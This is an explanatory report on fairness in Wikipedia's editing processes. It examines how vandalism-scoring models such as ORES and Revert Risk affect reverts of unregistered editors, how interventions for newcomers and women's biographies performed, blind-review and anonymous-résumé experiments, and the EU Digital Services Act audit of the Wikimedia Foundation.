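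ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, gives each edit a score from 0 to 1, the predicted probability that the edit is damaging. Its developers trained it partly on edits that volunteers had labelled as damaging or harmless without seeing who made them. The rest of the training data was edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. The score depends on both the edit and the editor, including whether the editor has an account.

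Halfaker and Geiger describe ORES as an attempt to share control over such software. Volunteers who wanted to remove vandalism quickly built most early patrol tools, and many well-meaning newcomers received impersonal warnings as a result. With ORES, volunteers could choose training data and request models for their own language. By 2020 it had 110 models covering 44 languages.

RCFilters turns the scores into coloured flags on Recent Changes, with yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". A lower threshold catches more damage but also flags more harmless edits. In an example from the Wikimedia Foundation's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a threshold of 0.148 catches about 91% of damaging edits.

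### Counting the same suspicion twice

In *Profiling vandalism in Wikipedia* (2016), the philosopher Paul de Laat argues that vandalism-scoring tools invite patrollers to count anonymity twice. The score already reflects that an editor has no account, and patrollers who can also see this may add their own suspicion to the score.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose the score correctly gives an unregistered editor's edit a 40% chance of being damaging, or odds of 2 to 3. Those odds already include a fourfold increase because the editor has no account. A patroller who multiplies by four again gets odds of 8 to 3, or 73%, and may undo an edit that has a 60% chance of being harmless.

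De Laat's examples were Huggle and STiki, two other patrolling programs. Huggle marks edits from unregistered editors with a grey square, and patrollers can pick them out of the queue. STiki prevents this by presenting edits in a fixed order, but patrollers judging an edit can still see whether the editor has an account.

De Laat's simplest remedy is to keep anonymity in the score but hide it from patrollers. More radically, he proposes removing it from the scores as well. He argues that Wikipedia invites everyone to edit, so singling out people who do so without registering breaks its social contract. The Signpost was not fully persuaded and called this contract "alleged". De Laat estimates that unregistered editors were responsible for about 97% of vandalism, though he warns that his numbers are rough. A tool that ignored such a strong clue would probably miss more damage or flag more harmless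 edits.

De Laat inferred the double counting from the design of the tools and did not measure what patrollers did.

### Edits on either side of a threshold

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker measured the effect of flags in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* using a regression discontinuity design, which compares edits that score just above the threshold for a flag with edits that score just below it. If the threshold is 0.50, an edit that scores 0.51 gets the flag and one that scores 0.49 does not, although the two are about equally likely to be damaging. If patrollers revert many more of the edits just above the threshold, the flag is probably the reason.

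The researchers used edits made to 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They excluded bot edits and kept only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. About 14.2 million edits fell that close to the yellow threshold, 2.3 million to the orange and 390,000 to the red, and the researchers analysed a weighted sample of them. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

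Let *p* be the probability of a revert, *d* the distance of the score from the threshold, and *F* = 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 if not. The model is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bd* + *τF* + *cdF*

The term *a* allows each language edition its own usual revert rate. The terms with *b* and *c* account for the gradual rise in reverts as scores rise, which can be steeper on one side of the threshold. *τ* is the remaining sudden jump at the threshold. For the yellow flag, *τ* was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4. On English Wikipedia, this corresponds to a rise in the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17%.

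The jump differed between registered and unregistered editors:

| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 5.7 points |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 points |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.7 points |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% | 29.0 points |

Without a flag, patrollers reverted unregistered editors' edits two to three times as often as registered editors' edits with similar scores. With a flag, the gap shrank from 8.9 points to 4.9 at the yellow threshold and from 18.0 to 5.7 at the orange. TeBlunthuis and colleagues think patrollers were already checking unregistered editors closely, so the flags mostly drew their attention to damage by registered editors that they would otherwise have missed.

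At the red threshold the pattern reversed slightly, and the flag had a larger effect on unregistered editors. The researchers give this result less weight because far fewer edits score so high. Some editions also have bots that revert edits automatically at that threshold, so the jump there may not reflect human decisions.

The flags moved the system closer to demographic parity, but unregistered editors did not benefit directly, because patrollers reverted more of their flagged edits too. If the additional reverts removed real damage, readers benefited and registered editors lost an unfair advantage, but the flags spread unfair treatment more evenly if many of the additional reverted edits were harmless.

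TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that ORES itself was biased, overestimating how often unregistered editors' edits were damaging. An auditor who tested only the model would have called it unfair, yet its flags narrowed the gap in patrollers' decisions. The bias also makes equal revert rates a poor target. Because the model exaggerates the risk from unregistered editors, their edits are on average less likely to be damaging than registered editors' edits with the same score, so patrollers should revert them less often. The bias could also explain part of the smaller jump, because patrollers who checked flagged edits by unregistered editors would have found less to undo.

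### Did the flags lead to more wrongful reverts?

Nobody has a list of which edits deserved to stay, so the researchers judged reverts by other editors' reactions. They called a revert "controversial" if someone other than the original editor or the patroller undid it. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, the orange flag lowered the controversial share from 3.08% to 2.81%, and the red flag lowered it from 3.33% to 2.92%. The yellow flag had no clear effect. The researchers read this as evidence that flags reduced the rate at which patrollers rejected good edits.

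Their figures suggest a less favourable reading. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, patrollers would revert 335, and about 10 of those reverts would be controversial (3.08% of 335). Just above the threshold, they would revert 502, and about 14 would be controversial (2.81% of 502). Each revert was slightly less likely to be controversial, but there were so many more reverts that an unregistered editor whose edit was flagged was more likely to suffer a controversial revert.

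The measure also does not count wrongful reverts that nobody notices. A newcomer's good edit to an obscure article may have no third person to defend it. Disputes could also become rarer without any improvement in the decisions if the flag makes other editors more willing to trust the patroller.

### Results that depend on the setting

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also compared registered editors with and without user pages, and here the yellow flag widened the gap in revert rates from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. At the higher thresholds, the researchers could not detect a difference in the flags' effects on the two groups.

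One possible explanation is that patrollers had paid little attention to missing user pages before, so the flag had little excess scrutiny to replace. The flag may even have prompted patrollers to look at who made the edit and treat a red name as confirmation of the flag. The researchers conclude that flags may replace some social cues and reinforce others, and that it is hard to predict which.

Community size may also matter. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same method to about four million edits from 17 of the language editions. They classed editions with fewer than 100,000 edits a month as small and those with more than 500,000 as large. In small editions, the yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 2.6 for registered editors and 1.3 for unregistered ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.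 In medium-sized editions it widened the gap, and in large ones it made no detectable difference.

In a 2026 summary of *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, Hill describes this follow-up as replicating much of the original work. The two studies agree that, with all editions pooled, the yellow flag affected registered editors more. But they disagree greatly about how large the flags' effects are, even though their periods and language editions overlap. Wang and Zhu found that the yellow flag raised the odds of a revert by only about 2% overall, while the earlier study, by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, found that it more than tripled them. One possible reason is that the earlier study sampled edits from soon after each edition introduced the scores, when patrollers may have been keener to try them.

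The difference between small and large editions also raises a doubt about the table above. The model behind it has a separate usual revert rate for each edition but a single flag effect for all of them. The figures for English Wikipedia, the largest edition, therefore depend partly on how patrollers behaved in other languages. If flags work differently in large communities, as Wang and Zhu found, those figures may be wrong.

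Neither study can show how Wikipedia would have treated unregistered editors without ORES. Both measure effects only on edits that score close to a threshold, and many edits score far from one. Flags might draw patrollers away from unflagged edits, which would help unregistered editors whose work scores low, but a comparison at the threshold would miss this. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare the periods before and after ORES arrived but gave up because revert rates varied too much over time.

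The studies also do not test de Laat's main proposal. Chance determines which of two similar edits gets a flag, but editors choose whether to register an account. Registered and unregistered editors may differ in ways the score does not capture, so the gap between them below the threshold is not purely a measure of patrollers' prejudice.

### The models that replaced ORES

The Wikimedia Foundation has since developed a family of models called Revert Risk, which predict whether someone will revert an edit. The old scores remain, and in February 2026 the Foundation's engineers were still fixing an outage in the ORES filters on Recent Changes.

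Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) describe a version that covers 47 languages in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. They trained it on edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on edits from the following week. They measured fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which here is the rate at which a model predicted reverts for unregistered editors divided by the rate for registered editors. Because a revert is unwelcome, a ratio above 1 is unfavourable to unregistered editors.

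The table compares three models. The second column shows how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reverted edit than to one that stayed. The third shows the share of flagged edits that were reverted when the threshold is set to catch 75% of all reverted edits.

| Model | Correct ranking | Flagged edits that were reverted | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 84% | 22% | 20.02 |
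| New model, with information about the editor | 88% | 28% | 9.54 |
| New model, without it | 84% | 20% | 3.08 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues preferred the version with information about the editor. It is the most accurate overall, and its ratio is less than half that of ORES. The version without this information ranks edits about as well as ORES and has a far lower ratio, but patrollers would have to check about 40% more edits than with the preferred version to catch the same number of bad ones (0.28 ÷ 0.20 = 1.4).

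At its default threshold, the preferred model is also poor at telling unregistered editors' good edits from their bad ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it was right 55% of the time, while the version without information about the editor was right 64% of the time. Reverting every edit by an unregistered editor would have been right 50% of the time. A community can choose a different threshold, which would change these figures. For Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) also reports a particularly large improvement for anonymous editors from models that examine an edit's content.

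Trokhymovych and colleagues judge a ratio by how close it is to 7.93, the ratio in patrollers' actual reverts. By that standard, 9.54 is a good result and 3.08 is too low. But if patrollers are too hard on unregistered editors and often undo their harmless edits, 7.93 is itself too high, and a model that matches it reproduces their bias. The model will appear accurate because it predicts those reverts, and its flags may encourage more of them. ORES had some protection against this, because the volunteers who labelled its training data could not see who had made each edit.

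The Wikimedia Foundation also has a faster model that works in any language but is less fair than its multilingual model. The faster model's documentation, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, lists a possible bias against new and unregistered editors and recommends the multilingual model for anonymous edits where available. Still, the faster model was for some time the only option in Automoderator, software that reverts edits without waiting for a human. In November 2025 the Foundation let each Wikipedia switch to the multilingual model, expecting it to catch more bad edits with fewer mistakes.

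The Wikimedia Foundation has also been adding Revert Risk filters to Recent Changes on Wikipedias that never had ORES filters. For German Wikipedia, its engineers calculated the threshold at which the model would wrongly flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. An overall rate like this can hide a large difference between groups. If unregistered editors made one-sixth of those edits, the model could wrongly flag 40% of theirs and 10% of everyone else's, and the overall rate would still be 15%.

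### Temporary accounts

Wikipedia recently changed what patrollers can see about people who edit without logging in. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, these people now receive a temporary account with a name such as ~2025-82295-62, and most users can no longer see their IP addresses. Administrators and some experienced editors can still look them up. The Signpost reported that English Wikipedia was due to make the change on 4 November 2025.

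The purpose is privacy and security, including protection from political persecution. Patrollers can still tell from the unusual name that the editor has no account, so this is not the remedy that de Laat proposed. The Wikimedia Foundation confirmed that the scoring models also still treat these editors as unregistered. There was therefore little reason to expect patrollers to become more lenient.

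Early figures are consistent with that. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate the overall effects of the Temp Accounts minor pilot deployment* compared the 90 days before and after the change on a group of small wikis in late 2024 with the same periods in 2019 and 2022, and found no significant change in the revert rate for logged-out editors. The Foundation's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* found the same on 18 larger wikis in summer 2025, using 30-day periods.

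Administrators did change how they block people. On the larger wikis, the share of blocks that targeted IP addresses fell from 46.3% to 20.4%. The share had also fallen over the same weeks of 2024, from 37.8% to 32.6%, so about 20.7 points of the drop went beyond the usual summer decline. The total number of blocks did not change significantly. The shift away from blocking IP addresses may be a gain in fairness that revert rates do not capture, because a school or a household can share one address, and blocking it can shut out people who did nothing wrong.

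There is less evidence for English Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* covered it, Spanish Wikipedia and two other sites. The number of edits and the share made without logging in stayed about the same, and IP blocks again became less common, but the follow-up did not report revert rates.

Patrollers on English Wikipedia have complained that their work now takes longer. The Foundation examined records of investigations in *Estimating TA's potential impact on patrolling times* but published no estimate of any delay. In April 2026 it also surveyed people who patrol temporary accounts. *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey* records 676 responses, but the Foundation circulated the results only internally. The complaints matter for fairness because patrollers who find it harder to trace repeat vandals might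 become more suspicious of everyone with a temporary name.

Researchers could test de Laat's proposal directly by hiding editors' names from a random half of patrollers. Volunteers who also could not see the names would then judge a sample of the edits, including some that nobody reverted. If the patrollers who could not see names reverted fewer good edits by unregistered editors than the other patrollers did, and missed little additional vandalism, Wikipedia would have a strong reason to hide names during review.

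## Which changes to process have reduced unfairness, and by how much?

Few studies of changes to process have measured fairness directly. In one randomised experiment, peer reviewers favoured famous authors less when they could not see authors' names. In another, hiding applicants' names from French employers widened the gap between groups. Campaigns on Wikipedia have added and improved biographies of women, but the studies of these campaigns were not randomised. Wikipedia's own randomised trials have mostly concerned newcomers. Some changes led more newcomers to start or continue editing, but the trials did not measure whether the ratio of women to men changed.

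### Welcoming new editors

The Teahouse is a friendly help forum on English Wikipedia where volunteers answer newcomers' questions. Its founders wanted more newcomers, especially women, to keep editing. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) reports that 1,098 new editors took part between February and October 2012. Of the survey respondents who gave their gender, 32% were women, compared with 16% of new editors in an earlier study. The Teahouse may have attracted women, but women may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Morgan and colleagues say they cannot be sure that women took part at a higher rate than expected, because they had no comparable figures for all newcomers in 2012.

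Visitors to the Teahouse, a help forum, later made an average of 389 edits, while newcomers who were invited but did not visit made 76. People who visit a help forum are probably already keener to edit, so the Teahouse may not have caused the difference. Edit counts also varied so widely among visitors that a few prolific editors could account for much of the difference.

A later experiment avoided this problem by comparing all invited newcomers, whether or not they visited, with similar newcomers who were not invited. According to Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015), the researchers chose newcomers who had made at least five edits soon after registering and had no serious warnings. A bot invited 11,674 of them between October 2014 and January 2015, and a random control group of 3,092 got no invitation. In the preliminary results, invited newcomers were over 10% more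 likely to edit at least once three to four weeks after registering. They were also over 10% more likely to make at least five edits after two to six months.

The *p*-values for these two results were 0.048 and 0.031. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned comparison, because the researchers had planned six, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one falls below 0.05 by chance. However, three of the others pointed in the same direction. Morgan and Halfaker (2018) concluded in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* that invitations raised both short-term and long-term retention.

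Raising retention equally for women and men would not narrow Wikipedia's gender gap. Suppose 160 of 1,000 newcomers are women, and 10% of each sex normally stay. If Teahouse invitations raise that to 11%, about 18 women stay instead of 16, and about 92 men instead of 84. Wikipedia gains editors, but women are still 16% of those who stay. The preliminary results do not report women and men separately, so they cannot show whether the Teahouse narrowed the gap, which was its original aim.

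### Giving newcomers something easy to do

Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a randomised experiment with the Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game. Newcomers loved it, but it had no effect on how much they later contributed.

The Newcomer Homepage had similarly disappointing results in a much larger test. It gives new editors a list of articles that need simple improvements, links to help pages and the name of an experienced editor they can ask for advice. In *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested the homepage on 244,060 new accounts at 27 non-English Wikipedias, giving it to a randomly selected 80% of them.

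The homepage slightly increased the share of newcomers who made an edit within a day that nobody soon reverted. Warncke-Wang and colleagues describe this as roughly a 1% increase in the odds, but their estimate of 0.036 is on a logarithmic scale, so the increase is larger:

*e*^0.036 ≈ 1.037, or 3.7%

For someone who registered on a desktop computer at a typical wiki, the chance of making such an edit rose from about 25.9% to 26.6%. The homepage had no detectable effect on whether newcomers came back, how many edits they made or how often other editors reverted them, partly because suggested edits tended to replace edits people would have made anyway.

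About 26% of newcomers were already trying to edit an article when they registered, and the invitation to visit the homepage seems to have distracted them. Based on the model, the share of desktop users in this group who completed an edit fell from about 44% to 43%, while the share rose from about 23.5% to 24.8% among those who had not been editing. The developers have since changed the design so that people can finish their edit before they hear about the homepage.

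Warncke-Wang and colleagues suggested that newcomers needed more guidance with the editing itself. The "Add a link" tool provides some by proposing a link from a word in one article to another article, which the newcomer only has to accept or reject. In a trial with 130,179 new accounts on ten Wikipedias, the share who made a first edit rose from 20.7% to 24.2%, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. This increase of 3.5 percentage points is about five times the homepage's effect.

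The Foundation also reports that newcomers with "Add a link" were 16.2% more likely to return, almost the same as the increase in first edits. If the 16.2% figure covers all new accounts, the tool produced more first-time editors without making each of them more likely to come back. According to the Foundation, a similar tool for adding images on mobile phones raised first edits by 17.0% and retention by 24.3%.

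Making edits easy can also create work for other people. Editors asked the Foundation to introduce "Add a link" gradually on English Wikipedia, which allowed a comparison between newcomers with and without the tool. The Foundation planned to use the comparison to judge whether the benefits justified the extra work for patrollers.

None of these trials measured fairness. Warncke-Wang and colleagues expected the homepage to be particularly helpful for underrepresented groups, but they did not set out to increase diversity.

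### Campaigns to write about women

Campaigns can change what Wikipedia covers without first changing who edits it. Langrock and González-Bailón (2022), in *Gender Divide in Wikipedia*, evaluated Art+Feminism, which covers women and non-binary artists, and 500 Women Scientists, which covers women in science. Both campaigns hold "edit-a-thons", events where people meet to write and improve articles.

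The researchers examined more than 11,000 biographies, about 3,000 of which volunteers had created or edited at campaign events. They compared the campaign biographies with those of men in the same professions, and with those of women and men in sport and politics, which the campaigns did not cover. Ladyzhensky's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* reports that the campaign biographies were longer and attracted more views on average than men's biographies or other women's.

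Only about 250 of the 3,000 biographies were new, so most of the work went into existing articles. The campaigns therefore look less successful when measured by women's share of biographies, which 250 new articles would barely change. Based on the June 2026 figures in the first section, raising that share from 20.4% to 21.4% would take about 27,000 new biographies of women, with none of men. But improving the biography of a woman whom many people look up may do more for readers than adding one that nobody visits.

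The campaigns improved articles about women more than they made those articles easier to find. Links from other pages account for an estimated 20% of Wikipedia's traffic, but the campaign articles had fewer infoboxes, the summary panels that often link to related pages. Articles about institutions and mentors also mentioned women less often. A reader following links is therefore less likely to reach an article about a female artist than one about a male artist. Langrock and González-Bailón recommend that campaigns add infoboxes and links from other pages.

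The study was not randomised, and volunteers may have chosen women who were already attracting attention, which would explain some of the additional views. A campaign could test its effect by listing more women than it has time to cover and choosing at random which ones to cover. It could test the recommendation about links in the same way. "Add a link" might even help if the Foundation made it suggest links to women's biographies more often.

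In *Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia*, Krivaa and Coscia (2024) studied people born between 1750 and 1950 who had articles in several languages. They counted how often each biography mentioned the others and removed the statistically weak connections. With the strictest filter, 52% of women but 40% of men still had at least one connection. They infer that women have needed stronger ties to other notable people to get an article.

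Volunteers hold a campaign for women's biographies every March, so the researchers expected a smaller gap among articles created in that month. The gap was 5.5 percentage points in March, compared with 12.3 in the rest of the year. This fits their explanation, but the main network included only 1,235 women. If a twelfth of the articles dated from March, the March figure would rest on about 100 women and have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so chance could easily account for the difference.

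Krivaa and Coscia also found no gap among articles added since 2019, but they warn against reading this as proof of progress. The number of notable people born between 1750 and 1950 is limited, so editors may have run out of men to add.

### From "American novelists" to automatic categories

Wikipedia's categories affect where readers find an article. In 2013, the novelist Amanda Filipacchi noticed that editors were removing women from "American novelists" and had moved her to "American female novelists". After widespread criticism, editors created "American male novelists". This removed the asymmetry, but nobody seems to have measured whether it changed which novelists people read.

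Wikipedia already had a rule against this kind of separation. Editors may create a category for women in a profession, but each woman in it should also be in a gender-neutral category for that profession. A chemist, for example, could be in both "Women chemists" and "20th-century chemists".

Damadi found that editors often fail to follow the rule. Of the 79 people in "Women chemists", 18 could not be found under chemists in any other way. Men could not be listed only as male chemists, because no such category existed. Across English Wikipedia, he counted 11,049 categories for women with no equivalent for men, and 4,355 for men with no equivalent for women. The categories for men were almost all in sport, where women and men usually compete separately.

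Damadi found more than twenty categories for female nurses, far more than for male nurses, even though women are the subjects of over 92% of nursing biographies. Some women's categories draw attention to women in fields that men dominate, but that does not explain the ones for nurses.

His proposed redesign would let software build the categories. The Wikidata database stores attributes such as a person's occupation, gender, nationality, religion and ethnicity. When a reader asked for architects, the software would find everyone with that occupation, group them by each attribute and create a category for every value. A Muslim woman who is an architect would appear under architects, women architects, Muslim architects and Muslim women architects. Men would also have a category, and everyone would stay on the main list.

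Damadi built a prototype and ran it on 88,939 biographies outside Wikipedia. It produced matching categories for women and men in professions where Wikipedia had a category only for women. This shows that the software can work, but no readers or editors used it in their normal activities, so there is no evidence that it changed what people read or how they thought about women in these professions. Damadi leaves the long-term effects to future research.

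A live version would depend on how complete Wikidata is. The prototype's page for Canadian musicians by ethnicity listed six people, only one of them white, which suggests that Wikidata rarely records ethnicity for white people. If so, the software would label minorities and leave most white people unlabelled, much as Wikipedia does now.

Labelling every group equally can also produce irrelevant labels. Wikipedia's editors deleted the category "Jewish mathematicians" after one of them remarked that there was no Jewish way of doing mathematics. Damadi's software would automatically restore it, along with categories for mathematicians of every other religion in the database. He objects to labelling nurses as women when gender has nothing to do with their work, but his redesign would keep that label and add one for men. A simpler change would be to have a bot find people like the 18 chemists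 and add them to a general category. This would fix the clearest violations of the existing rule without creating thousands of new labels.

### Hiding names

Names and photographs can influence decisions about people. Hiding this information is one of the few process changes that researchers have tested in randomised experiments that directly measured unequal treatment.

At the conference mentioned in the first section, prestigious authors' scores fell after peer reviewers could no longer see authors' names. That was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the papers or the reviewers could also have lowered the scores. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) avoided this problem in *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* by testing both systems at the same conference in the same year. Four reviewers assessed each of 500 computer science papers, and only two of the four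 could see who had written it.

Reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from prestigious institutions, even after the researchers accounted for the other reviewers' scores. The odds of a favourable recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for famous authors and those at top universities, and about 2.1 times as high for those at top companies. If a paper had a 40% chance of a favourable recommendation without its famous author's name, showing the name would raise that to about 52%.

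This is strong evidence that hiding names can reduce an advantage based on reputation, though it may not remove all of it, because reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper. The evidence about gender is much weaker, because the experiment found no statistically significant effect for papers by women.

Hiring provides a warning. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, studied a randomised trial by France's public employment service. Participating firms received either ordinary résumés or résumés without names and other identifying details. The researchers compared candidates who came from immigrant families or lived in deprived neighbourhoods with everyone else. The approximate chances of an interview were:

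| Résumés | Immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods | Other candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With names | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | 0.80 |
| Without names | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 | 0.27 |

Hiding names made the gap much wider. One explanation is that the firms that volunteered for the trial were already relatively open to minority candidates. Names and addresses may also have helped recruiters interpret a résumé. For example, a recruiter might overlook a period of unemployment if the address showed that the candidate lived in an area with few jobs.

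The result shows that the effect of anonymous applications depends on how decision-makers were using the hidden information. It does not show that anonymity always does harm, because firms that discriminate probably had less interest in volunteering, and a compulsory rule would cover them too. On Wikipedia, hiding unfamiliar names should help newcomers if patrollers treat those names as a reason for suspicion, but it could hurt them if some patrollers treat the names as a reason to be patient and correct a mistake instead of reverting it.

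### Is it easier to fix algorithms than people?

These mixed results could be a reason to put more effort into improving algorithms. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the behavioural scientist Sendhil Mullainathan uses two studies he co-wrote to argue that algorithmic bias is easier to detect and correct than human bias.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent invented résumés to real employers. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews than similar applicants with Black-sounding names. The researchers had to create the résumés, fax them to employers, set up telephone numbers and wait months for replies. Their results showed average discrimination but could not identify which firms were responsible. Mullainathan adds that training people to overcome unconscious bias appears to have only modest effects.

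The second study examined the healthcare software described earlier, which used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Software of this kind has affected about 100 million people in the United States. The researchers could run patients' records through the program and compare the results by race, which Mullainathan describes as a routine statistical exercise. They calculated that removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who received extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a corrected prototype, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free assistance.

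He is right about cases like this one. The bias had an identifiable source, a single correction could reach every hospital that installed it, and anyone with the records could check the new version before it affected patients. By comparison, an experiment on retention at the Teahouse took months to collect data, and its preliminary results were borderline.

Mullainathan acknowledges that the argument depends on access to the program and its data. He says algorithms can reduce discrimination with "proper regulation", which did not exist when he was writing, and calls for rules on storing data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors. Without such access, the auditor in Barcelona could not test the recruitment platform the way Mullainathan tested the healthcare software.

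A corrected program can also leave the original cause in place. Better predictions of illness would direct more help to Black patients, but would not remove the barriers that had kept them from getting care. Mullainathan acknowledges that better algorithms will not resolve deep, structural bias.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a clearer example because it learned its bias against women from people's past hiring decisions at the company. Logg (2019) argues in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* that the outrage should have been directed at the people who made those decisions. Abandoning the tool would not correct their habits, and would discard a useful way of detecting them. Correcting only the tool would also leave those habits in place, so managers could still favour men when interviewing the candidates it recommended.

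Mullainathan compares updating software with changing people's hearts and minds, which also leaves out process-level interventions that do neither. The organisers of the computer science conference only had to withhold authors' names from peer reviewers. They didn't have to make the reviewers less impressed by famous authors, and they could measure the effect in a single round of reviews. The modest results of bias training are a reason to doubt training, but they don't justify doubting every change to how people work.

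Which change is easier therefore depends on where the gap arises. Correcting a program is usually the easiest first step if it gives unequal results for people with equal needs or qualifications, but it may not help if the gap appears when people decide how to use those results. The first study of patrol flags in the previous section found that a biased model could narrow a gap in human decisions, so an auditor has to measure both what the program produces and what people do after a correction.

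Software can help even where no program is to blame, as with Wikipedia's missing biographies. It can suggest subjects, add links or arrange categories, and some of these changes are easy to verify. Confirming that all 79 women chemists appear in the general list, for example, would take seconds. But adding an 80th would still require a volunteer to write her biography and other editors to accept it.

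## Do audits required by law examine processes well enough?

Audits required by law have mostly not examined processes well enough so far. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society and to pay for an independent audit every year. This duty is much broader than the one in New York City's Local Law 144, which covers only hiring software. But in the first DSA audits, auditors mainly checked whether platforms had suitable procedures and documents. Wikipedia's auditor left out everything volunteers do.

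### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, their operators have to:

1. **Assess systemic risks.** According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, these include illegal content, disinformation, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children.
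2. **Reduce those risks** with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.
3. **Pay for an independent audit.** The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative.
4. **Respond to the auditor's recommendations** in a public report, if any rating is less than fully positive.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

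The Act lists non-discrimination among the fundamental rights, so unequal treatment of women or ethnic minorities can count as a systemic risk. But it does not require a specific measure, such as the disparate impact ratio, or specify how large a gap must be before a platform has to act. An article in Lawfare points out that platforms and auditors received little guidance and largely had to invent the process themselves. Still, the first reports gave the public information it had never had. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls them an important step towards transparency and accountability.

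### Wikipedia's first audit

The Commission regards the Wikimedia Foundation as Wikipedia's operator, so these duties fall on the Foundation. *Policies and risk-mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (Fahy, Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Foundation carried them out. It started with risks it had already identified in its human rights work. For each one, it assessed how far the risk applied to Wikipedia, whether it was systemic in the EU, and how much it resulted from Wikipedia's design or use. The Foundation then estimated each risk's likelihood and impact, allowing for existing protections.

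This produced a list of 11 risks. One was disinformation about elections and civic life, and another was disinformation about history and geography. The Foundation's measures against election disinformation included an online course for editors, temporary response teams of staff and volunteers, and a 24-hour channel for reporting bomb threats against polling stations. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Foundation made disinformation and harassment its immediate priorities.

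The auditor, Holistic AI, sells software for AI governance. It rated the Foundation's handling of systemic risks "positive with comments". Of the 19 platforms and search engines audited that year, only Wikipedia received no negative conclusions on any duty, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact from the accounting firm KPMG.

Holistic AI agreed that disinformation was a serious risk for Wikipedia, because anyone can edit it and readers trust an encyclopedia more than a social media post. It judged the Foundation's measures reasonable, proportionate and effective. According to Fahy and colleagues, the evidence was mostly policies, guidelines, training and plans, including plans for moderation tools that the Foundation had yet to develop. They mention no test of how quickly editors found and removed false claims. Holistic AI also asked the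 Foundation to explain when it would complete each measure and how the measure would reduce the risk. An auditor would seem to need that information before judging the measures effective.

The Foundation accepted some recommendations more fully than others:

| Holistic AI's recommendation | The Foundation's response |
|---|---|
| Write separate terms of use for the EU, without references to foreign law | It would review its existing terms to make them less centred on the United States |
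| Explain how risks differ between regions and languages | It added an analysis of small language communities to its next risk assessment |
| Follow the EU's code of practice on disinformation, and take part if applicable | It would monitor the code, which it regarded as part of an evolving body of good practice |

The second response is the most relevant to fairness. The Foundation acknowledged that editions in minority languages may be more vulnerable to disinformation because fewer people write and patrol them, and it cited the Croatian edition as a known case. Readers of a small edition may therefore get a less reliable encyclopedia, which is a quality-of-service harm. The audit prompted the Foundation to examine this problem.

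### The decisions that the audit left out

Holistic AI audited only what the Foundation does directly, not the actions of volunteers, so it did not examine how editors judge notability, delete articles or revert newcomers' work. Even if the Foundation listed unequal coverage among its 11 risks, an audit with this scope could not have traced its main causes. Making harassment a priority addresses one part of how editors are treated, but not whether patrollers are too hard on people without accounts.

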